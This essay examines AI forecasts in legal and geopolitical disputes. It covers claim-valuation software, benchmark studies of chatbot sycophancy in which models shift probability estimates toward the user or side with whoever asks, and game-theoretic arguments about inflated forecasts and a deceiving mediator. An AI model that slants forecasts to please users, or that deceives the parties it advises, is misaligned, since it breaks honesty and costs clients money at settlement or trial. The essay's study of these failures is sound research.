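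A forecasting company may benefit from reporting less certainty than it has. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that earns money from the time users spend on it but also wants a reputation for precision. The true probability of a good market is always 5% or 95%. For some weightings of the two aims, the platform does best by reporting 15% and 85%, because less certain users stay longer to look for more information. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster that knows nothing about the process can pass a calibration test in the long run, but according to Jain and Perchet, knowledge is valuable to a strategic forecaster because it lets the forecaster manipulate more.

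### Rival states that cannot show their forecasts

Some people hope that AI forecasts could prevent wars the way a shared forecast can prevent a trial. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI forecasting could give leaders nonpartisan insights in a crisis, and that systems built by different organisations may independently produce similar forecasts.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100, where a war would cost each $20. If both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept nothing less, so no division satisfies both. He notes that this reasoning exactly parallels economic work on bargaining before a trial.

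Fearon gives three reasons why states may disagree about who would win a war. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric, analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated, or each side may have military secrets. A trusted AI forecast could plausibly help with the first two, but secrets are harder to deal with because a state often can't reveal them without losing the advantage they give.

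His example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more than the Russians did about how well its own army could fight. If Japan could have convinced Russia of this, Russia might have made concessions. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's statements about the quality of its army, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it.

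In a lawsuit, a party with good news usually has a reason to show it, so silence suggests bad news. But a state with a brilliant secret plan also stays silent, so its rival can't tell whether silence means strength or weakness. Even a perfect AI forecast of Japan's chances against Russia would not have solved this problem if the forecast depended on Japan's secret plan, because Russia would have wanted to know why it was so high.

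A forecast based only on public information avoids this difficulty. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested whether language models could make such forecasts about an ongoing war. The models answered 42 questions with checkable answers, using only what was publicly available at each of 11 moments. Rivals could share such forecasts, but each would still adjust them for what it secretly knew.

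States might also use AI to learn about their own strength in private. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer and, before responding, can spend resources to find out secretly how strong it is. The state making the offer would like to give just enough to make its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting. But an indifferent rival gains the most from learning its strength, and it fights if it turns out to be stronger than expected.

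In this model, cheaper information can make war more or less likely. The risk is highest when learning is moderately expensive. With the values that Gibilisco and colleagues use in one illustration, their formulas give a one-in-six chance of war when learning is very cheap. The chance rises to one in three as learning becomes more expensive, then drops to zero when learning costs too much to be worthwhile, because neither side then knows more than the other. At moderate costs, the rival learns its own strength less often, which lowers the risk, but the other state also makes less generous offers, which raises the risk by more. In other conditions, learning can prevent a war, because a state discovers that it is weaker than it thought and accepts an offer it would have refused. An AI system that made a previously unaffordable assessment affordable but still expensive could therefore increase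 the risk, while one that made it almost free might reduce it again.

States can agree completely about the odds and still go to war. Fearon's other main explanation is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose one state would have a 70% chance of winning if it attacked first, but only 40% if its rival did, and a war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 60% of the prize to that state and 50% to its rival. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division can give both sides enough to hold back. An accurate forecast would only show each side how much it could gain by striking first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same argument to rivalry over AI itself, and finds the commitment problem more dangerous than the problem of secrets.

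*War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides which disputes end in war. Forecasts also have to be usable in a crisis, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that miscalculation could be especially likely when leaders face huge streams of AI-generated data and have little time. The case for using AI forecasts to prevent war is strongest when leaders are deceiving themselves, and weak when they have successfully misled their opponents.

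### Insurers and injury lawyers in 2026

The commercial rivalry closest to Gans's model is between insurers and injured people's lawyers, who bargain over personal injury claims. Both sides now use software to value claims, though most of the public information about this comes from companies and lawyers with something to sell.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*, whose author works for a legal technology vendor, traces insurers' use of software to value injury claims back 30 years. The best-known program, Colossus, applies more than 10,000 rules to coded information about injuries and treatment, and more than 70% of insurers reportedly still use it. The article also cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that 78% of property and casualty insurers use generative AI, but only 4% use it on a large scale. Newer tools help adjusters, the insurers' employees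 who assess claims, read what the other side sends them. In *Advancing Bodily Injury Claims Through Continuous Innovation*, the data company Verisk advertises one that summarizes a claimant's documents and picks out points relevant to the valuation.

On the claimants' side, the ABA Journal reported in 2025 that 37% of personal injury lawyers used generative AI at work, compared with 31% of all lawyers. *Meet the legal AI startup helping David take on Goliath* (Chittum, 2026) describes Eve, whose software helps claimants' law firms manage their cases. By the end of September 2026, nearly 2,000 firms were using it on more than 350,000 cases. Over 50,000 of those had closed, for a total of more than $3.5 billion. These appear to be company figures, and they are not compared with what similar clients would have received without the software.

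A rival company, EvenUp, may do more to reduce the insurers' advantage in information. *Dan Ivtsan in Insurance Thought Leadership*, a page published by the vendor Steno, says that EvenUp has collected settlement figures from more than 2,000 claimants' firms. Insurers already knew what they had paid on thousands of similar claims, while a small law firm knew only its own results. If the pooled figures are accurate, both sides can base their estimates on similar evidence, which should bring the estimates closer together. The page also mentions Mighty, a startup with an AI agent that negotiates injury settlements.

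The best-documented private forecast led the side that held it to go to trial rather than settle. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports that some claimants' firms now test their arguments on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors. He recounts a case from *JuryBall*, a book by three trial lawyers that promotes the method. A victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico had been offered $15 million. The mock juries suggested that even a bad result at trial would bring at least $77 million, so the lawyers went to trial, and the jury awarded $485 million.

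The forecast was right that the offer was too low, but one success, chosen by people who sell the method, is little evidence of its accuracy. The method also involves a form of forecast shopping, because the lawyers test versions of an argument on different groups of mock jurors until they find the strongest. Some of that version's apparent advantage will be luck, so its results will tend to overstate what a real jury would award. A new group of mock jurors who heard only the final version would give a fairer estimate.

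Each side tends to describe the other as better equipped. Eve's chief executive told Chittum that technology companies had long underserved claimants' lawyers. A defence lawyer told Rabb that his opponents in a recent brain-injury trial had far more information about potential jurors than he did. In PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026), another insurance-defence lawyer says that claimants' firms use AI to pick out the cases most likely to produce enormous verdicts. That claim is second-hand, and like the others it supports the case for buying more software or raising premiums. *The AI Arms Race in Claims* (Mingopoulos, 2026), paid for by a company that sells to insurers, warns of a flood of AI-written demands and recommends using AI to check them against medical and billing records. The industry is already arguing about who should pay for such tools.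 Claims Journal's *AI for the Defense* (2026) covers a survey on whether insurers or their law firms should, commissioned by an association of claims and litigation managers.

None of these sources gives calibration figures for the valuations or shows that they have made settlements more or less common. Jergler (2026), in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?*, discusses whether AI estimates could bring the two sides closer together. The theory suggests that this depends on whether the sides show each other their estimates.

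Insurers have good reasons to keep their valuations private, even though a claimant's lawyer can safely assume that a valuation exists and, by Gans's reasoning, should infer that a hidden one is high. An insurer handles thousands of claims, and if it showed its low valuations, every claimant who didn't see one would know to ask for more. By never showing any, it prevents claimants from learning anything from its silence. A claimant would also have trouble verifying a valuation that came from the insurer's own software and choice of inputs.

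A lawsuit may force a party to disclose some of this information. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers from a policyholder-side firm advise policyholders suing over coverage to demand the data used to train the insurer's AI. They argue that software designed to optimise payouts could support a claim that the insurer acted in bad faith. An insurer that takes this risk seriously has to consider how its private valuation would look beside its offer if a court saw both.

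## Clients who want good news: chatbots in settlement talks

Insurers and law firms pay for their forecasts, but a client can get one from a chatbot before hiring a lawyer. In November 2026, according to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers were complaining that AI made cases harder to settle by giving clients unrealistic expectations, supplying wrong or irrelevant case law and making clients second-guess their lawyers. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reports similar accounts from two law firms. At one in Ohio, some clients use AI's advice to tell their lawyers what outcome to expect, even when it contradicts what the lawyers have told them. At the other, in Ontario, an employment lawyer has had to talk frankly with clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims after using AI. Both firms now cover AI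 use in their agreements with new clients.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from lawyers whose advice the chatbots compete with. Lawyers notice the clients who argue with them and may never hear about a chatbot that agreed. The reports include no settlement rates and no comparison between clients who used AI and clients who didn't. Litigants, such as the dismissed workers in Mexico City, were also overconfident before chatbots existed. When a client and a lawyer disagree, the lawyer may be the one who is wrong, since lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases too.

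Some lawyers hold the opposite view. *AI and mediation*, a commentary in the Jax Daily Record, argues that software that analyses thousands of verdicts and settlements keeps clients from being too confident. Both views could be right about different products. A program that looks up similar cases doesn't need to know what the client hopes for, but clients usually reveal this when they talk to a chatbot. A federal judge in Connecticut urged lawyers to resist clients who demand AI legal research, because the technology "aims to please" (Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*). *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, suggests that an agreeable chatbot could make a weak claim seem worth filing, but did not test this.

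### How a client's hopes get into the number

A forecast can be too favourable even if the system has no tendency to please anyone, because the client supplies the facts and may leave out a damaging email. Suppose a group of suppliers all give the same description of their case. Of these, 80% have no such email and win 80% of the time. The other 20% have left one out and win 30% of the time. A forecast of 70% is then right for the group as a whole but 40 points too high for a supplier that left out an email.

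*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems ask clients the questions a good lawyer would ask. Legal experts rewrote 461 Chinese and US court cases in two versions, one with what the client believed and one with what the court found. The two versions conflicted on about two-thirds of the facts. An AI system played the client, and the model under test could ask it up to ten questions before writing a legal analysis. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, asked only 58% of the questions that the experts considered necessary, and Claude Opus 4.7 asked 36%. Some models accepted the client's legal theory, asked questions that tended to confirm it and used it in their analysis. They also did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk. The models didn't estimate the chance of winning, but a forecast based on such an interview would have the same gaps.

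Clients also reveal what they want to hear. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this moves the forecasts of nine models, several of them among the strongest available in autumn 2026. The study used eight questions, such as how likely it is that a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease will be approved by 2040. Each model answered 100 times without context and 100 times after each of several lines in which the user stated a belief or a financial interest. The score is the average shift toward the user's belief or interest, as a percentage of the largest shift possible, so a move from 50% to 55% counts as 10. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9, Claude Opus 5.5 10, Kimi K3 20 and DeepSeek's model 35.

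The movement was often lopsided. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their forecasts 1% to 7% of the remaining distance towards 100% for users who expected the event, and 22% to 34% of the distance towards 0% for users who doubted it. If the same happened with a lawsuit that the model would otherwise put at 50%, a hopeful supplier would be told at most 54%, while a dismissive restaurant chain would be told that the supplier's chance was between 33% and 39%. These figures are a rough guide at best. Phan and colleagues chose seven of the eight questions because forecasts had moved on them in earlier tests, so forecasts on typical questions probably move less. In the question about a financial interest, users hoped that an AI investment bubble would not burst, and the models lowered their estimate of the chance that it would. But in earlier tests they had also lowered it for users who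 stood to gain from a crash, so some of that shift had little to do with pleasing the user.

Sycophancy is usually attributed to training on human approval. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. In 2025 OpenAI partly blamed an episode of excessive flattery on a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy can start earlier in training. The researchers tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, they scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of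 4.2 percentage points. However, these models were small, and their developers did not tune them on feedback from millions of users. The finding shows that user approval isn't necessary for sycophancy, but it may still contribute to sycophancy in commercial chatbots.

A chatbot that agrees with a client's forecast can make the client more confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies how such answers shape people's beliefs. Suppose a supplier believes it has a 70% chance of winning, and the chatbot repeats that figure. If the supplier treats this as an independent second opinion, the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or 84%, although the supplier has learned nothing about the case.

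### How far a forecast should move

Some movement towards the client's view is reasonable, because a confident client may have good evidence that it hasn't mentioned. The lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how much. Those who put their chances at 27% on average succeeded 48% of the time, and those who said 81% succeeded 63% of the time. Statisticians often compare such changes in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On this scale, success rates rose a quarter as much as confidence:

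[log(0.63/0.37) − log(0.48/0.52)] / [log(0.81/0.19) − log(0.27/0.73)] ≈ 0.25

A forecaster who knows nothing else about a case should therefore move their estimate about a quarter as far as the lawyer's opinion moves. A forecaster who has read the file should move it less, because the lawyer's confidence comes partly from facts in the file.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They ask a model how likely an outcome X is, how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X happened, and how likely E would be if X didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X once it has seen E:

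P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|¬X)(1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model estimates that two negotiators have a 50% chance of reaching a deal. It also estimates that 60% of successful talks and 30% of failed talks start with a friendly opening. After a friendly opening, its forecast of a deal should rise to 67%. If the forecast rises to 75% instead, the model has overreacted by 8 points, based on its own estimates.

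Atwell and colleagues then ask the question twice more, first adding that a named third person believes X will happen, then that the user believes it ("I believe"). If the forecast moves further for the user than for the third person, the content of the opinion can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. They tested six models on forecasting how conversations, including negotiations, would end, and on judging whether actions were moral and whether they were socially acceptable in a particular country.

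| Model | Total shift towards the user (log-odds) | What 50% would become | Extra shift for the user over a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | 76% | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 65% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 63% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 60% | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 54% | 0.07 |

All six models shifted more toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third person, though most of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred in both cases. A bigger problem was that, before anyone expressed an opinion, the models' answers typically differed from what Bayes' rule required by 20 to 45 points. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by between −3 and +6 points overall. It raised the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually lowered it when the model had underreacted. This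 follows almost from arithmetic alone, because an upward push moves a forecast that is too high further from the target and one that is too low closer to it.

BASIL's target also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so it can't show how much weight a client's opinion deserves. This matters when trying to cure sycophancy, because a model trained to ignore its users might also ignore a supplier who corrects a wrong date in the contract. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as giving a user's belief more weight than it deserves as evidence, and recommends judging any remedy partly by how much legitimate updating it preserves.

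In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) avoid most of this difficulty by choosing factual questions on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't. They tested 18 models on 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one, and used other AI models to convert the wording of the answers into probabilities. A score of 20 means the answer moves a fifth as far as the user's belief, in log-odds. In conversation, the leading models scored from 1 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2).

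Suppose the supplier and the chain each sound 90% sure of winning, and the model would otherwise give each side a 50% chance. With a score of 28, the model would put the supplier's chance of winning at 65% when advising the supplier and 35% when advising the chain. That 30-point gap is about the largest that still allows them to settle. With GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7, the figures would be 54% and 46%, a gap that would hardly affect the talks.

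### The same dispute from both sides

The most direct test would be to ask a model for the plaintiff's chance of winning the same lawsuit, first as the plaintiff and then as the defendant, and compare the answers. No published experiment seems to have done this. Christian and Mazor (2026) came closest in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 everyday disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritances and child custody. Each prompt contained both parties' full accounts, and the model had to say which side it would take. Only the labels changed between prompts, so that each party was "me" in some and "them" in others.

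GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both favoured whoever was asking. Changing which party was labelled as the user moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with a party by 9.3 on average, and Qwen's by 16.1. In an evenly balanced dispute, a change of 9.3 would take the probability of siding with that party from about 1% to 99%. In a minority of disputes, though, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

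These figures would exaggerate the effect on a forecast. The model had to answer with a single word, and it may be more willing to take a user's side than to predict that a judge will. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. A proper test with a lawsuit would need two versions. In the first, both sides would submit the same file, so any gap between their forecasts would come from sycophancy. In the second, each side would write its own account, which would show how much the choice of facts adds to the gap. Researchers could then compare the gap with the largest one that still allows a settlement.

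Telling a model to be fair does not reliably work. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side instead. Hiding which party was the user worked better. They replaced "me" and "them" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", put the question to a fresh copy of the model, and showed its answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 accepted this blind answer 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, but both accepted it more often when it favoured the user. A client can avoid that bias by asking only the blind version. Wording may help too, since *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were less sycophantic when users asked questions than when they made statements, and more sycophantic when users wrote in the first person. None of these methods helps if the client's description leaves out damaging evidence, such as an email.

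### Why a false belief can pay

A client might still do better in negotiations with a forecast that is too high. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example has a 50% chance of winning its claim for 100 (in thousands of dollars), and each side's costs are 15. If both sides know this, the supplier will accept 35 or more, the chain will pay up to 65, and they settle at 50. If the supplier sincerely believes its chance is 70%, it won't take less than 55, and they settle at 60, which is 10 more than it would get with an accurate forecast.

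The chain can be certain that the true figure is 50%, not the supplier's 70%, and still prefer paying 60 to a trial that would cost it 65 on average. It only has to see that the supplier will refuse anything below 55. The forecast therefore works if the supplier believes it, whereas one selected to impress an opponent has to convince the opponent. Economists use the term *commitment* for cases where a party gains from being unable to back down. A supplier that knew the truth could pretend to have the same limit, but the chain might call its bluff.

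False confidence can even let a supplier profit from a worthless claim. If the true chance of winning is 10%, a trial would bring the supplier 10 on average and cost it 15, so a supplier that knew this could not credibly threaten to go to trial. If it believes the chance is 30%, it will go to trial unless it is offered at least 15. The chain would lose 25 on average at trial, so they settle at 20. An adviser who cared only about the client's money would have a reason to inflate the forecast, and the client might be grateful afterwards.

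### A game of chicken that the client can't leave

The chain can have an agreeable chatbot too. The table shows what happens if one or both forecasts are off by 20 points in the user's favour. A misled supplier then believes it has a 70% chance, and a misled chain believes the supplier has a 30% chance.

| Who is misled | Outcome | Supplier ends up with | Chain pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Settlement | 50 | 50 |
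| Only the supplier | Settlement | 60 | 60 |
| Only the chain | Settlement | 40 | 40 |
| Both | Trial | 35 on average | 65 on average |

This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but they crash if neither gives way. Giving way is better when the opponent is certain to hold firm. In that case, the supplier gets 40 instead of 35 if it gives way, and the chain pays 60 instead of 65 if it does.

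Suppose a share q of the supplier's possible opponents are misled. A slanted forecast earns the supplier 60 − 25q on average, and an honest one earns it 50 − 10q. The slanted forecast earns more only if fewer than two-thirds of opponents are misled. If clients on both sides kept switching to whichever kind of forecast did better, two-thirds of them would end up with slanted forecasts, and four in nine disputes would go to trial. The average plaintiff would receive about 43 and the average defendant would pay about 57, so both would be worse off than if everyone had an honest forecast.

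A driver in a game of chicken can watch the other car and swerve at the last moment, but a misled client doesn't know that it is playing, so it can't do the same. Suppose the misled chain offers 45, the most it is willing to pay. A trial is worth 35 to the supplier, so the supplier should accept at once. But it wrongly believes that a trial is worth 55, so it reasonably refuses. If the supplier had known the true figure, it could have asked for 60 and come down when it saw that the chain wouldn't move.

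The slant also has to be the right size. Against a chain with an honest forecast, adding 30 points to the supplier's forecast would raise the settlement to 65. Adding 31 would send the case to trial, where the supplier would get 35 on average. A system can't choose the best slant without information about the chain's beliefs and trial costs. Sycophancy depends on the client's hopes instead, so it tends to make overconfident clients even more confident.

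The supplier can get much of the same advantage from an honest forecast. It can learn that its chance is 50% and still tell its lawyer to refuse anything below 55. The chain may doubt that the supplier will stick to this instruction, so the instruction is a weaker commitment than a sincere belief. But the supplier has chosen the risk and can withdraw the instruction if the chain proves just as stubborn. It also needs the true figure for other decisions, such as whether to sue, how much to spend on an expert witness and whether to borrow against the expected award.

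A company whose system serves both plaintiffs and defendants has another reason to keep its forecasts honest. If the system misleads only one side, that user gains what the other side loses, and if it misleads both, each loses 15. Slanting every forecast towards the person who asks therefore can't improve the average result for its users and can make it much worse. The slant would also have to be kept secret to work, because a client who knew that the system added 20 points would subtract them.

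However, an honest forecast can leave an individual client with less money. A supplier with an honest forecast settles for 40 instead of 50 if the chain has been misled. The supplier would not recover the 10 by using a slanted forecast, because the case would then go to trial.

### Private advice and public argument

Lawyers' professional rules separate what a lawyer tells the client from what the lawyer argues on the client's behalf. Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states have adopted in various forms, requires a lawyer to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. According to the official comment, the prospect of displeasing the client is no reason to hold back. Rule 4.1 forbids knowingly false statements of material fact to the other side, but under its comment, estimates of a claim's value and statements about what a client would accept don't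 normally count as statements of fact. The supplier's lawyer can therefore tell the supplier that its chance is 50% and still argue forcefully to the other side that it is 60%.

AI companies' published rules for their models make a similar distinction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated in its confidence and shouldn't tell even white lies. These standards cover sincere assertions, so arguing a side at a user's request doesn't count as lying. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user, and that the facts in its answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. By that standard, the supplier and the chain should get the same probability if they give the model the same facts. The CheatBench scores of 9 and 10 show that even some of the least sycophantic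 models from both companies don't fully meet this standard.

Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) argues that lawyers' duties now include finding and correcting misunderstandings that clients get from AI, before unrealistic expectations take hold. It also warns that clients' AI prompts may not stay private, because opponents have started to demand them as evidence. A supplier that asked a chatbot for the highest number it could get away with might have to hand over that request.

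### Encouragement, arguable numbers and shared systems

A supplier that is dreading the trial may want to hear that it will win, and good morale might make it a better witness. A system can encourage it by talking about the strengths of the case and the preparation still to do, without changing the forecast. It can also leave the number out if the client would rather not know. But a client can't usefully consent to a false number. If it asks to hear 70% whatever the truth is, the answer gives it no information, and if it forgets that it asked, it is back in the game of chicken. The client needs an accurate figure right up to the verdict, because the chain can make a new offer at any time before then.

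Other clients want the highest arguable number to show an opponent. This is a request for advocacy, and a system can meet it honestly if it states the conditions the number depends on. Suppose the supplier has an 80% chance of winning if the judge accepts its reading of the contract and a 20% chance otherwise, and the judge is equally likely to accept or reject that reading. The overall forecast is 50%. The supplier can truthfully write that it has an 80% chance if the court accepts its reading, and then argue that the court should. If it omits the condition and presents the 80% as an AI system's independent forecast, it misleads its opponent.

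A developer might word such a task like the prompt in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tells an AI advocate to make the strongest argument for one party while remaining honest and faithful to the facts. An advocate can still mislead by omission. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes selective use of the facts, more than simple agreement, as the main risk when a model writes for one side.

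Models also seem less careful when they have a task to complete. All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested deferred more to a user's assumptions when given an instruction than when asked a question. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 1 to 19, and GLM-5.2's from 28 to 70. The test included only instructions for which accuracy clearly mattered, so the increase didn't come from harmless exercises. A client who asks for a persuasive letter could end up believing the number in it. The system should therefore also give the client the plain forecast, clearly separated from the letter.

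Conflict-of-interest rules bar lawyers from representing opponents in the same lawsuit, but a chatbot can easily advise the supplier in one conversation and the chain in another. Its forecasts may differ because each side has told it different things in confidence, but not because the sides want different answers. It shouldn't use the supplier's damaging email to adjust the chain's forecast, because the change would reveal that such evidence existed.

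If both sides know they share the system, it can act as a mediator. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 from a guarantor who would pay at most $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000. The parties then broke the deadlock on their own, apparently helped by their shared scepticism about the AI. ChatGPT's figure was a proposal rather than a forecast, so it could be useful without being accurate.

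A mediator may be tempted to make each side more pessimistic. Suppose the supplier puts its chance of winning at 90%, the chain puts the supplier's chance at 10%, and each moves to the midpoint between its own view and the forecast it receives. If both receive the honest forecast of 50%, they end up at 70% and 30% and go to trial. If the supplier is told 40% and the chain 60%, they end up at 65% and 35%, which is just close enough to settle at 50. The lie saves them 30 in legal costs and favours neither side.

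Giving each side a falsely pessimistic forecast works only if the two sides never compare reports and the forecasts sway them equally. If the supplier believed its forecast and the chain didn't, the supplier would give up money because its own adviser had deceived it. The researchers in Mexico City used a more honest way to temper both sides' expectations. In the second phase, they showed workers and employers different figures, all of which were true.

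## Forecasts that change what they predict: the case of a bank run

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. For example, a forecast that gives the supplier a 90% chance can alarm the restaurant chain into hiring a specialist, which cuts that chance to 60%. A bank run is a more extreme case. Banks lend out most of their customers' deposits, so a bank can fail if many customers withdraw at once. Anyone who expects a run therefore has good reason to withdraw early, and a trusted AI system may cause a run by announcing that one is likely.

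### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read a forecast can act in ways that defeat it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave the best-known reply, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their reasoning. Let P be the published forecast and p the value that results once people have read it. A function R describes how they react:

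p = R(P)

The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*, because the function leaves it unchanged.

Suppose farmers plant more wheat when the forecast price is higher, and the larger harvest pushes the actual price down. If a forecast of P dollars leads to a harvest price of 12 − 0.5P dollars, then a forecast of $10 leads to a price of $7, and a forecast of $6 leads to a price of $9. Only a forecast of $8 matches the price it leads to.

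Suppose the chance of an event depends on the forecast, and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%. After a forecast of 0% the chance can't be below the forecast, and after a forecast of 100% it can't be above it. The two must therefore be equal at some forecast, which is a fixed point. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once, provided that they are bounded and that people's reactions have no sudden jumps.

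Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how much people believe the forecast. Suppose the farmers expected $10 before the forecast, and now expect the average of $10 and the published figure. The correct public forecast is then $7.60. A forecaster that assumed the farmers would fully believe it and published $8 would be wrong.

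There may also be no correct forecast. Suppose the chain hires the specialist only if the forecast is above 75%. The supplier's chance is then 60% if the forecast is above 75% and 90% otherwise, so no forecast is correct. Markets can have the same problem for subtler reasons. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

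In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that random forecasts partly solve this problem. A company that handled many disputes like the supplier's could toss a coin each time and report either 75% or 76%. Half of the chains would keep their lawyers and half would hire specialists, so the suppliers would win 75% of the cases overall, within a percentage point of each forecast. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always learn forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests, however abruptly people react. The algorithm needs only past forecasts and outcomes, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n observations.

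Forecasts can pass such tests without being useful. In the coin-tossing example, suppliers who receive a 75% forecast win 90% of the time, and those who receive 76% win 60% of the time. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be calibrated in the strictest sense and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an event always has the probability that the forecaster announces. Always forecasting 50% and always forecasting 100% are then both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has the best possible score, 0. Perdomo therefore asks for more than calibration, since a forecaster can do better by steering events. But people would not want a forecaster to improve its score by making a bank run certain.

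### Stable forecasts and forecasts that score best

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and gave it its present name. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The model's past data no longer describe the borrowers, because its predictions have changed what they pay.

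There are two ways to define the best forecast in this situation. Let S(r, q) be the expected score for reporting r when the true chance is q. A forecast p is *performatively stable* if no other report would score better against the chance that p itself produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other report would score better after allowing for the effect of that report on the event. In symbols:

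- stable: p maximises S(r, f(p)) over all reports r
- optimal: p maximises S(r, f(r)) over all reports r

A strictly proper scoring rule normally makes reporting one's true belief the only best choice. Under such a rule, every stable forecast is a fixed point, but an optimal forecast is not necessarily one.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is about 77%, which is honest because it matches the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast is 90%, although heads then comes up only 80% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.170, the lowest possible, compared with 0.179 for the stable forecast, because the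 exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

A forecaster can often reach the stable forecast by retraining on new data. In the coin example, it would start by forecasting 50%, and heads would come up 70% of the time. It would then forecast 70%, heads would come up 75% of the time, and the forecast would soon settle near 77%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. If any of their conditions fails, the forecast may never settle. A forecaster that retrained on disputes like the supplier's would switch between 60% and 90% forever, because forecasting either figure produces the other.

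### Three honest forecasts of the same bank run

Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do from people who do the same. Drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy, which makes a forecast traffic jam less likely. As long as their response doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes, only one forecast can be correct. Depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to, so several forecasts can each be correct if everyone believes them.

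Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run as their example. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p of a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

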